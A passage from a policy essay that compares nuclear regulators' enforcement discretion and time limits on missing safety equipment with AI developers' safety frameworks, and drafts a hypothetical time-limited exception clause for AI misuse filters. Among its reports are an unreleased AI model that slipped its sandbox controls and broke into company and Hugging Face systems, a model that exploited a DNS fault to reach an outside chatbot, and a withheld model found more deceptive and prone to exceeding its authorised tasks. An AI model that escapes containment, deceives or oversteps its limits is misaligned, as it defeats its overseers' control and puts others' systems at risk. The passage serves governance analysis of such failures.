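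The penalty was $60,000. The licensee's corrective actions would normally have reduced it to zero, but the NRC imposed the full base amount because of the plant's "particularly poor performance" before and during the NOED. The company accepted the decision and said it would pay, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC also cited but did not fine the employee who had removed the document.

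The omission may have added little danger. The NRC (2002) reported that the licensee later determined the damaged generator could have done its job, and a consultant had earlier judged D6 far from failure. An emergency would have required only about half its full load, and the engine wears much more slowly at low load. But nobody had established that the generator could do its job in April, when the NRC had to decide. The fine was a fifth of what NRC analysts had once estimated a single day's shutdown would cost, $300,000. A licensee weighing only the money would have had little reason to volunteer bad news, although an investigation of individual employees is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

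The case also shows a weakness in the NRC's independent check. The agency's analysts did their own calculations but relied on the licensee to identify the likely cause. The NRC had circulated the 1996 warning itself but did not mention it in the letter granting the request.

### Palo Verde, 2016 to 2017: 62 days by amendment

At 03:56 on 15 December 2016, less than an hour into a routine test, a connecting rod failed in a diesel generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The engine broke apart and threw oil and metal onto the floor. The operators declared an alert, the second-lowest of the four emergency levels, and ended it about two and a half hours later.

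The unit's original 1987 licence had allowed 72 hours with one generator out of service, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Leaks*. The NRC had approved a longer time in 2006, and the limit was now ten days. That was too short for the repair but long enough to apply for an emergency amendment, so the plant did not need a NOED.

The licensee, Arizona Public Service, asked on 21 December for a total of 21 days so that it could continue the repair and investigate the cause without shutting down. It was bringing in three portable diesel generators and a portable pump to feed the steam generators. The plant also had two generators for use in a blackout, each able to carry the full load. The NRC approved the request on 23 December. Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, told the commissioners' assistants that the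 staff would judge any further request on its own merits. A week later the licensee asked for a total of 62 days, and the NRC approved this on 4 January 2017, the day before the 21 days ran out. This request relied on a calculation of the plant's overall risk with the precautions in place.

An NRC special inspection team visited in February and reported that a fatigue crack had been growing in the rod since 2013 (NRC, *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, 2017). The most probable origin was a crankshaft housing left misaligned by a rod failure in 1986. The licensee had tested the rod with ultrasound in October 2013, but the crack was then too small for the equipment to detect. The team found no violations, and the licensee found no sign of the same problem in the plant's other five generators.

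An NRC analyst had roughly estimated the risk from the failure at 3.7 in a million to inform the decision on whether to send the team. This is about seven times the NOED threshold, but the two figures measure different things. The estimate covered the 30 days before the failure, when the generator might not have worked if needed, and did not account for the portable equipment. It also assumed that the other generators might share the fault, which the inspection did not support.

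Randazzo (2017) reported in the Arizona Republic article *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup* that Unit 3 ran for 57 days during the repairs. Leaked documents showed strong disagreement among the NRC's experts. Staff had filed two formal dissents, called differing professional opinions, each of which goes to a review panel.

In June 2017, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists raised a related objection with the commissioners in *Two Faceted Approach to LOCA/LOOP Licensing Basis* (2017). With one generator out of service, a large pipe break and a grid failure would leave the plant relying on the other generator, and if that failed too, the plant could not meet its design criteria. In 2015 the NRC had cited this same combination when it planned to refuse a similar request from the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. Lochbaum argued that the agency had given different answers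 to essentially the same question.

The NRC replied in September, citing its 1980 letter, that a plant does not have to meet the single-failure criterion during a completion time. It admitted that its staff had mistakenly applied the criterion to Cook, but gave other reasons for the different outcomes. Cook's licensee could not identify why its generator had failed, could not rule out the same fault in the other generator, and had not shown that its risk model was good enough. Palo Verde's licensee had identified the cause of its failure and shown that the other generators did not share it. One reviewer in the NRC's electrical engineering branch formally refused to concur with the reply.

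The reply explains the difference between Cook and Palo Verde reasonably well, at least for the second amendment, but it is less convincing on the length of the extension. If the criterion does not apply during a completion time, the same argument would justify 200 days as well as 62. The NRC acknowledged that the real question was "to what extent it should be allowed". Following the review panel's recommendations, it agreed to consider whether its guidance needed to be clearer about long one-off extensions and about a maximum time that would apply even when the calculated risk was low.

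In May 2019 the NRC let Palo Verde adopt risk-informed completion times, which normally cannot exceed 30 days. The 2017 amendment had allowed more than twice that. The 52 days it added do not appear on the NRC's list of NOEDs, so a single amendment can add more time than several NOEDs without changing the number of NOEDs.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002: a postponed inspection

FirstEnergy, the licensee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, did not need a NOED to delay an inspection in 2001, because the inspection deadline was not in the plant's licence. That August the NRC had asked operators of pressurised-water reactors about cracking in the nozzles that carry control rods through the top of the reactor vessel. It wanted operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling outage planned for the spring. NRC staff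 drafted an order to shut the plant down but did not issue it. In late November they accepted a compromise that let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity in the vessel head. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was left to hold in the coolant.

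The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the staff had made the decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also found that the staff had in effect required absolute proof of danger before ordering a shutdown, when they should have asked whether they had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed these conclusions and defended the decision.

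In 2004 the General Accounting Office criticised how the NRC reached the decision. The agency had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant in such a case, so its staff borrowed the guidance for licence changes. They did not always follow it and kept poor records of how they applied it. Their risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still above the level the NRC generally accepts.

The staff were considering cracks and did not know about the corrosion, so the cavity alone does not prove that the decision was unreasonable. The auditors' criticisms of the process are stronger evidence that it was. Doubt counts against a licensee that asks for a NOED, but it favoured the licensee at Davis-Besse because the plant would keep running unless the NRC acted. The licence prohibited any leakage through the vessel itself, but that limit could force a shutdown only after someone had found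 a leak.

### How far the cases generalise

In most of these cases, the hardest question was whether the remaining equipment had the same weakness, and licensees often have only days or hours to answer it. Wolf Creek's licensee saw no sign of the fault in its second air conditioner and left the chance of a shared failure unchanged in its calculation. Prairie Island's staff did not tell the NRC about a cause that affected both generators. Palo Verde obtained its 62 days partly by ruling out a shared fault, which Cook could not do.

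The cases cannot show how often such answers are wrong. The NRC's refusal of Wolf Creek's request is one of only two refusals on its list, and Prairie Island and Davis-Besse are well documented because something went wrong. The most recent entry on the list as of December 2025, a grant to the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, may be more typical. The NRC confirmed it on 19 November 2025, when the plant was already under increased NRC oversight for poor maintenance of an emergency feedwater pump. Increased oversight therefore does not by itself rule out a NOED, although the list does not identify the equipment covered by this one.

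Prairie Island's omission became known only because the licensee identified the cause three weeks later and shut the reactor down. If its staff had kept dismissing the oil as a cause and both engines had kept passing their tests, the NOED would have looked ordinary.

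## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about proceeding without a safeguard

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which serve a similar purpose to a reactor's technical specifications. A framework lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer requires once a model has those abilities. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, protect the public after release. Others apply during training, such as cutting the model off from the internet or preventing theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer writes the framework and can change it without asking a regulator, whereas a reactor licensee needs a licence amendment to change its technical specifications.

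### Anthropic's earlier and current policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that principle and also covered a model that already needed safeguards the company did not yet have. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker or simpler to set up. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If no interim measure was good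 enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

Like a limiting condition for operation, that clause allowed compensatory measures and named a safe state. But it set no fixed time limit, so an interim measure could have stayed in place indefinitely.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version now in force, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and explains the change as a response to competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company accepts that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

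The argument has some force, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. But it concerns long pauses that would make a company lose its competitive position. A developer whose monitoring system has been broken for a week could stop and repair it without falling far behind, so competition is a weak reason for having no deadline in that case.

### The clauses compared

Anthropic's current policy has no provision labelled as an exception. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the safeguards it has in place. It must then either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". A missing safeguard therefore does not by itself stop training or deployment.

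OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower clause, which lets the company "adjust" its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. The framework otherwise requires safeguards before release for models that reach a High level of capability, and during development as well for models that reach the Critical level. Before adjusting these requirements, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a system and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

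The clause does not cover a safeguard that is late or has stopped working. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still using the existing version to rate models in September.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. The summary on Google DeepMind's website, *Frontier Safety*, describes plans for reducing severe risks once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but it describes no exceptions to those plans. The February 2025 version of the framework made Google's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

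The table compares all three developers on the same questions. The entries for Google DeepMind are based on its summary, which is much shorter than the full framework.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, summary of version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause? | Any "noteworthy changes and deviations" from the safeguards in a Risk Report | A rival's release of a "high-risk" system without similar protections | No exception described; plans to reduce risk apply "when such capability levels are attained" |
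| Is there a time limit? | No, even for "temporary" changes | No | None described |
| What must happen when the time ends? | Nothing specified; the company should try to ensure that ongoing changes do not "significantly increase the level of risk" | Nothing specified | Nothing described |
| Who approves? | Nobody named for a single deviation; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the next Risk Report | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Not described |
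| Who outside is told? | The public, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports" | The public | External parties, "where required or appropriate" |
| Is it recorded as a breach? | No, if the company tracks and reports it | No, if OpenAI meets the conditions | Not described |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a time limit on proceeding without a safeguard, so neither has to specify a safe state to enter when time runs out. Their exceptions also differ from an NRC Notice of Enforcement Discretion because the company itself decides whether an exception applies, and a permitted departure does not count as a violation.

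If a safeguard lapsed at Anthropic, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each need only cover events up to 30 days before its publication, so a lapse just after one report's cut-off date might not be disclosed until the next report. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner for certain new models, but not for a lapsed safeguard.

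The policy is stricter when Anthropic relies on competition to justify going ahead. If industry-wide risk is high and a major part of Anthropic's case is that its own models add little to it, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also commits to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that could largely automate AI research, in which case it must show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The first commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the safeguards aren't ready.

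Google DeepMind added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but calls that section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

### OpenAI's 30-minute limit

OpenAI's operating rules, which it tightened after an incident in July 2026, come closest to setting a completion time. During an internal test of hacking ability, an unreleased model bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

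The model was not being monitored at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, so no exception was involved. A time limit on missing safeguards would have helped only if someone had first decided that the model needed the safeguard. Reactor operators face a similar problem when equipment fails without anyone noticing.

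OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system that followed. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Uncertainty is therefore a reason to pause, just as it counts against a licensee that asks the NRC for more time. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

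In a later incident, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this was a highest-priority alarm, staff overran the 30-minute limit by about two hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

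OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the control becomes unavailable, the output of its frontier research models stops too. For this one safeguard, the company allows almost no operation without it and has defined the safe state as stopped output. It can do so because stopping a research model harms nobody directly, whereas a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

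### Pausing, withholding a model and changing the rule

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a wider tightening, not just a reaction to the breach.

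One reason was a coming model, Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its strictest security standard and kept much of the rest paused until it met that standard. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The pauses had no fixed end dates and ended when conditions were met. This suits work that can safely stay stopped and avoids the pressure to restart that a deadline can create.

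Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

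This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a product that a company planned to sell. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. The loss in this case was limited because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. It would be harder to hold back a model with no replacement coming soon, or to withdraw one that customers already depended on.

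There appears to be no public example of OpenAI lowering its requirements under the clause about rivals. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. Doing so would normally add requirements, so the report is not evidence that Anthropic used an exception.

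A developer that can change a requirement has little need for exceptions to it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, to a new model. Anthropic said it made the change because the dangers the standard addressed did not warrant protection against those groups. That may be right, and the company published the change, but the timing doesn't show whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because of its risk analysis or because it would otherwise have failed to meet it.

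Anthropic's board approves each change to the company's safety framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some added checks, such as letting the trust request an outside review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

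Outside observers are now more likely to notice a departure while it is happening. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

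OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for a departure that lasts a few days than for a general assessment, because the departure may be over before anyone outside hears of it.

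Like the NRC's resident inspectors, these evaluators are close to the work, but they are there by agreement with the company. Each company's leadership makes the final decision on whether to proceed, so an evaluator who finds a safeguard missing can put pressure on the company but cannot order it to stop.

Anthropic's policy provides for two other outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, without judging whether the results were safe. Independent reviewers must also examine a Risk Report if the trust asks, or if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. They have 30 days to comment publicly. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. If a suspected breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly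 tell its board. It "may" also tell the public but does not have to.

### What the law requires

According to GovAI, legislation in California, New York and the European Union builds on the voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The law defines a large developer partly by annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

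SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not separately require them to report a departure from the framework that causes no such incident, so a developer could run without a required safeguard for a month and, if no incident resulted, would not have to report it under the incident rules.

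New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but does not take effect until January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record of each departure from a developer's safety framework. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to believe their adherence has been materially undermined. The assessment must list each time the developer did not follow its framework, and why. If there is a risk of further lapses, the developer must plan how to prevent them. Signatories may go ahead with a model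 only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable.

These duties may not apply to every promise in the documents compared above. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements and keeps the separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A company could therefore depart from its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the framework the law requires it to follow.

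OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The paper acknowledges that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

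## What a time-limited exception for AI would need, and where the comparison fails

### Nuclear regulation as a model for AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear field. Many cover the history of the atomic bomb, strategy between states or international agreements. A newer group covers domestic safety rules and treats the NRC, among other agencies, as a possible model. These works propose an outside regulator with the power to audit developers, risk limits set in advance, liability rules and incident reporting systems. As Hatz describes them, none considers how long a developer may keep running a model after a safeguard fails, so anyone who wants a completion time for AI has to infer one from the nuclear record.

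The closest proposal, *Affirmative safety* (2024), would put the burden of proof on AI developers. It points out that reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and proposes that AI developers likewise show that they keep risks below set limits. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argued more bluntly in TIME's *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that AI companies that compare their products to nuclear hazards "must be willing to take the analogy to completion" and accept the safety methods that go with it.

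AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy between nuclear technology and AI conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology, and warns that it raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. This is a strong objection to treating AI models like bomb material, but it matters less for a rule about what a company does when one of its own safeguards breaks, because that rule need not cover every use of AI. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear rule would not work for AI is informative.

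### Design features from the nuclear record

A clause should define a safeguard by its function, as reactor licences do when they require a pump to be operable. Anthropic had filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic would have met a clause that only required it to have filters, but would have breached one that required them to block harmful requests on every route to the model.

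The time limit has to start when the fault is discovered, because nobody can repair a fault they do not know about. In a reactor, regular tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden, and an AI clause would need them even more. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months before the company noticed. In a letter to Anthropic about a different failure, Rep. Casar's office noted that an incident in April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed something similar. Testing a filter should be much easier than starting a diesel generator. A program could send known harmful requests through every route each hour and raise an alarm if one got past the filter.

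The clause should also say who decides that a safeguard has failed and, unlike the NRC's template, how long they may take.

Each time limit needs a published reason, written before a safeguard fails, when nobody is under pressure to keep a product running. The limit should be shorter when more than one safeguard has failed, as in the NRC's template, although the Grand Gulf results show that the number of failures is only a rough guide to risk.

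The developer needs to have named and rehearsed a safe state for when the time runs out, and that state must not depend on the broken safeguard. The system should then enter that state unless someone with authority decides otherwise. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the reactor kept operating by default.

AI developers should not be able to plan on using an extension. Reactor licensees came to schedule maintenance using time limits that were meant for breakdowns. An AI developer that wants to replace a filter can usually run the new one alongside the old one first, so it has less excuse than a plant with two generators for operating without a safeguard during planned work.

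Finally, someone outside the company should decide on any extension and publish the decision. The overrun should still count as a breach. A public register should also include changes to the limit itself, because otherwise it would miss extra time granted by amendment, as at Palo Verde.

Current practice is far from this, as OpenAI's handling of a model that had pursued misaligned actions shows. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI restored access with a monitor that can pause a session, and that the user can then review the case and decide whether the model should continue. This means that the person who wants the work finished also decides whether to grant the extension.

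### A hypothetical clause for two filters

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. One filter checks each request before the model answers, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Either filter alone can block a harmful exchange, so the two resemble a reactor's two trains of safety equipment. No developer has adopted the clause below. Square brackets mark numbers that nobody can yet justify.

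Both filters must be operable on every access route to the model, except for researchers the developer has vetted and exempted by name. A filter is operable if it blocks at least [95%] of a secret set of harmful test requests and records what it blocks. Within [4 hours] of the first sign of a fault, staff must decide whether the filter is operable.

| Condition | Required action | Time from discovery |
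|---|---|---|
| One filter is inoperable on a route | Test the other filter on that route | 1 hour |
| | Store every conversation on the route and start reviewing suspicious ones | 1 hour |
| | Show that the other filter does not share the fault | [24 hours] |
| | Repair the broken filter and test it | [72 hours] |
| Both filters are inoperable, or staff cannot show that either works | Put the route in the safe state | 1 hour |
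| Staff miss any deadline above | Put the route in the safe state | 1 hour after the missed deadline |
| Any filter has failed | Search all conversations since its last successful test | [7 days] |

**Safe state:** The developer moves everyone on the route to an older model that it has assessed as too weak to need the filters.

An outside body may allow one extension of up to [48 hours] if the developer asks before the limit expires and the other filter works. It may not grant one for planned work or a product launch. If it has not answered by the time the limit expires, the route goes into the safe state. Running past the original limit is still a breach, even with an extension, and the outside body publishes its reasons within two working days of the repair or the move to the safe state.

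At 08:00 on Monday, staff confirm that a new way of wording requests gets past the answer filter. By 09:00 they have found that the request filter still blocks it. Engineers start retraining the answer filter, but on Wednesday they realise it will not be ready until midnight at the end of Thursday, 16 hours after the limit expires. The developer asks for 16 more hours. If the outside body refuses, users move to the older model by 09:00 on Thursday and return to the newer one early on Friday, once the retrained filter has passed its tests.

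Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes real-time filters, slower checks on stored conversations, vetting for exempt users and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the safeguards. Under a time-limited exception, the slower checks would be a compensatory measure and could not count as one of the two filters, because they can catch an attacker who comes back but cannot stop an answer that the attacker has already read.

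The safe state uses an older model because telling the newer model to refuse all questions about biology would depend on another filter. Using the older model also leaves customers with a working service. The developer would need to keep the older model available and practise the switch, much as a reactor licensee tests a standby generator.

### The numbers nobody can justify

A developer can set the one-hour limits through practice, by measuring how long it takes to test a filter or move users to another model. The 72-hour limit is harder to set.

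For a filter, the equivalent of a reactor's incremental core damage probability would be:

**Added expected harm = (expected harm per year with the filter out − expected harm per year with both filters working) × time out, in years**

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) broke expected harm into the number of attacks a year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. For biological weapons, they found that sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that their rate is effectively zero, that no one has seen a full attack of the relevant kind succeed, and that the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence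 to support a quantitative limit.

Cybercrime is better documented, and the paper gives an illustrative estimate that AI adds about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks when the public can use the most advanced models. The paper does not turn this into a time limit, but if a developer were willing to accept $1 billion of added harm, a figure that California's law uses in defining catastrophic risk, the limit would be about five days. However, the estimate scales with worldwide cybercrime losses, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so the limit could be anywhere from under three days to about 27. That range also reflects the whole effect of AI. To set a limit for one lost filter, the developer would need to know how much harm the filter normally prevents, and the paper's figures for the effect of safeguards are assumptions.

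NTI's *Risky Business* cites a finding that gives some basis for a limit measured in days. OpenAI found that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions to an AI system. An attacker who starts on the day a filter fails would therefore be unlikely to finish within 72 hours, and the stored conversations might reveal the attempt. But an attacker who is already months into a project may need only the one answer that the filter had been blocking. The finding may also be going out of date. Anterola and colleagues report that, on a test of practical virology knowledge where human experts score about 22%, a leading model scored about 30% in August 2024 and one scored about 52% in April 2026. They also found that AI help with a complete attack, as opposed to individual questions, was still low and uncertain.

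A developer could set a time limit without calculations to support it. The NRC's 72-hour limit for a diesel generator also appears to have come from judgement. The developer could start from how long its repairs usually take. Many software faults would take minutes to fix because engineers can restore the previous version, so 72 hours may be far too long for everything except retraining.

The engineers who set the early nuclear limits knew roughly how often pumps failed and how often the grid went down. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on which methods are the state of the art for AI. They explain that conventional probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, and that this assumption does not hold for a general-purpose model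 in open-ended use.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the main attempt to adapt the method, accepts this limit. It compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Assessors using its method place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind each choice. Bands that wide can separate a grave risk from a trivial one, but they are too coarse for a developer to use in deciding whether to allow three days or 30.

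### Repairing a safeguard or building one

Completion times are meant for equipment that once worked and that mechanics can repair. AI developers often face a different problem, when a model becomes capable enough to need a safeguard that nobody has finished building. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed interim measures in that situation. The nuclear equivalent would be to start a reactor before installing its second generator and count the construction as a repair. LCO 3.0.4 exists to prevent that kind of startup.

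The hypothetical clause should therefore cover only filters that have already passed their tests on that model. If a filter has never passed, the model should stay at the last stage that does not require one, such as internal testing, until the filter passes, however long that takes. A deadline would do harm here, because it would allow the model to be released for 72 hours with an unfinished filter.

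A broken filter is hard to distinguish from an inadequate one. The UK's AI Security Institute has found techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request in every system it has tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). If a filter had to block all such techniques to count as operable, none of those systems would have had an operable filter. The institute also found that experts needed 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. A workable definition might therefore require a filter to withstand a skilled tester for a stated number of hours, though nobody can yet justify a particular number.

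### Attackers, shared weaknesses and lasting harm

Taking a plant's backup generator apart does not make the grid more likely to fail, but an AI filter protects against people, who look for gaps and tell one another about them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a US radio station, reports that the cases included unnamed actors seeking help with research that could have led to biological weapons. Announcing that a filter is down could attract such people. The hypothetical clause therefore delays publication until the danger has passed, though an evaluator inside the company could be told at once.

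The eleven-month gap at Anthropic is some evidence on the other side. The company had another of its models read every message users sent in that time. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk. This is reassuring about one route, used by people with paid work to do, many of whom probably did not know that the filters were off. It also depends on the reviewing model having recognised high-risk conversations. But Anthropic also took the gap to mean that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

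Two filters may also be less independent than two generators. If a developer trained both filters on similar examples, one clever phrasing might get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different AI safety techniques would fail in the same circumstances, in which case extra layers would give less protection than they seem to. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, although this is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked.

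Filters are easier to check than generators in one respect. Staff at Prairie Island took weeks to accept that both generators were using the wrong oil, while a developer can try a newly discovered attack on the second filter in minutes. That test shows whether the known attack defeats both filters, but it does not show that they would fail separately against the next one.

The comparison is weakest where harm can continue after the safeguard is restored. If a reactor runs for three days with a backup generator out of service and nothing happens, the added risk ends once the generator is repaired. If thieves copy a model's weights during a three-day lapse in security, they still have the weights after security is restored, and can run the model without any filters for as long as they like. A core meltdown is also irreversible, but it is obvious when it happens. A theft might go unnoticed,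 so the developer could end the outage on time and record it as harmless.

The permitted time for security safeguards should therefore be close to zero unless the developer can disconnect the weights from any network during the repair. A time limit makes no sense for a model with published weights. Anterola and colleagues point out that anyone can copy such a model, retrain it and remove its safety layers, so the developer has no safe state to return to.

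Any limit for AI would also become outdated quickly. Some reactor time limits have lasted more than 40 years because the generators and the accidents they protect against have changed little. The practical difficulty of making a weapon now limits how much a model can help, but Anterola and colleagues describe this as an assumption that developers should monitor and treat as temporary. A limit written for one model should lapse when the developer releases a more capable one, unless the developer justifies the limit again.

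### The risk of stopping

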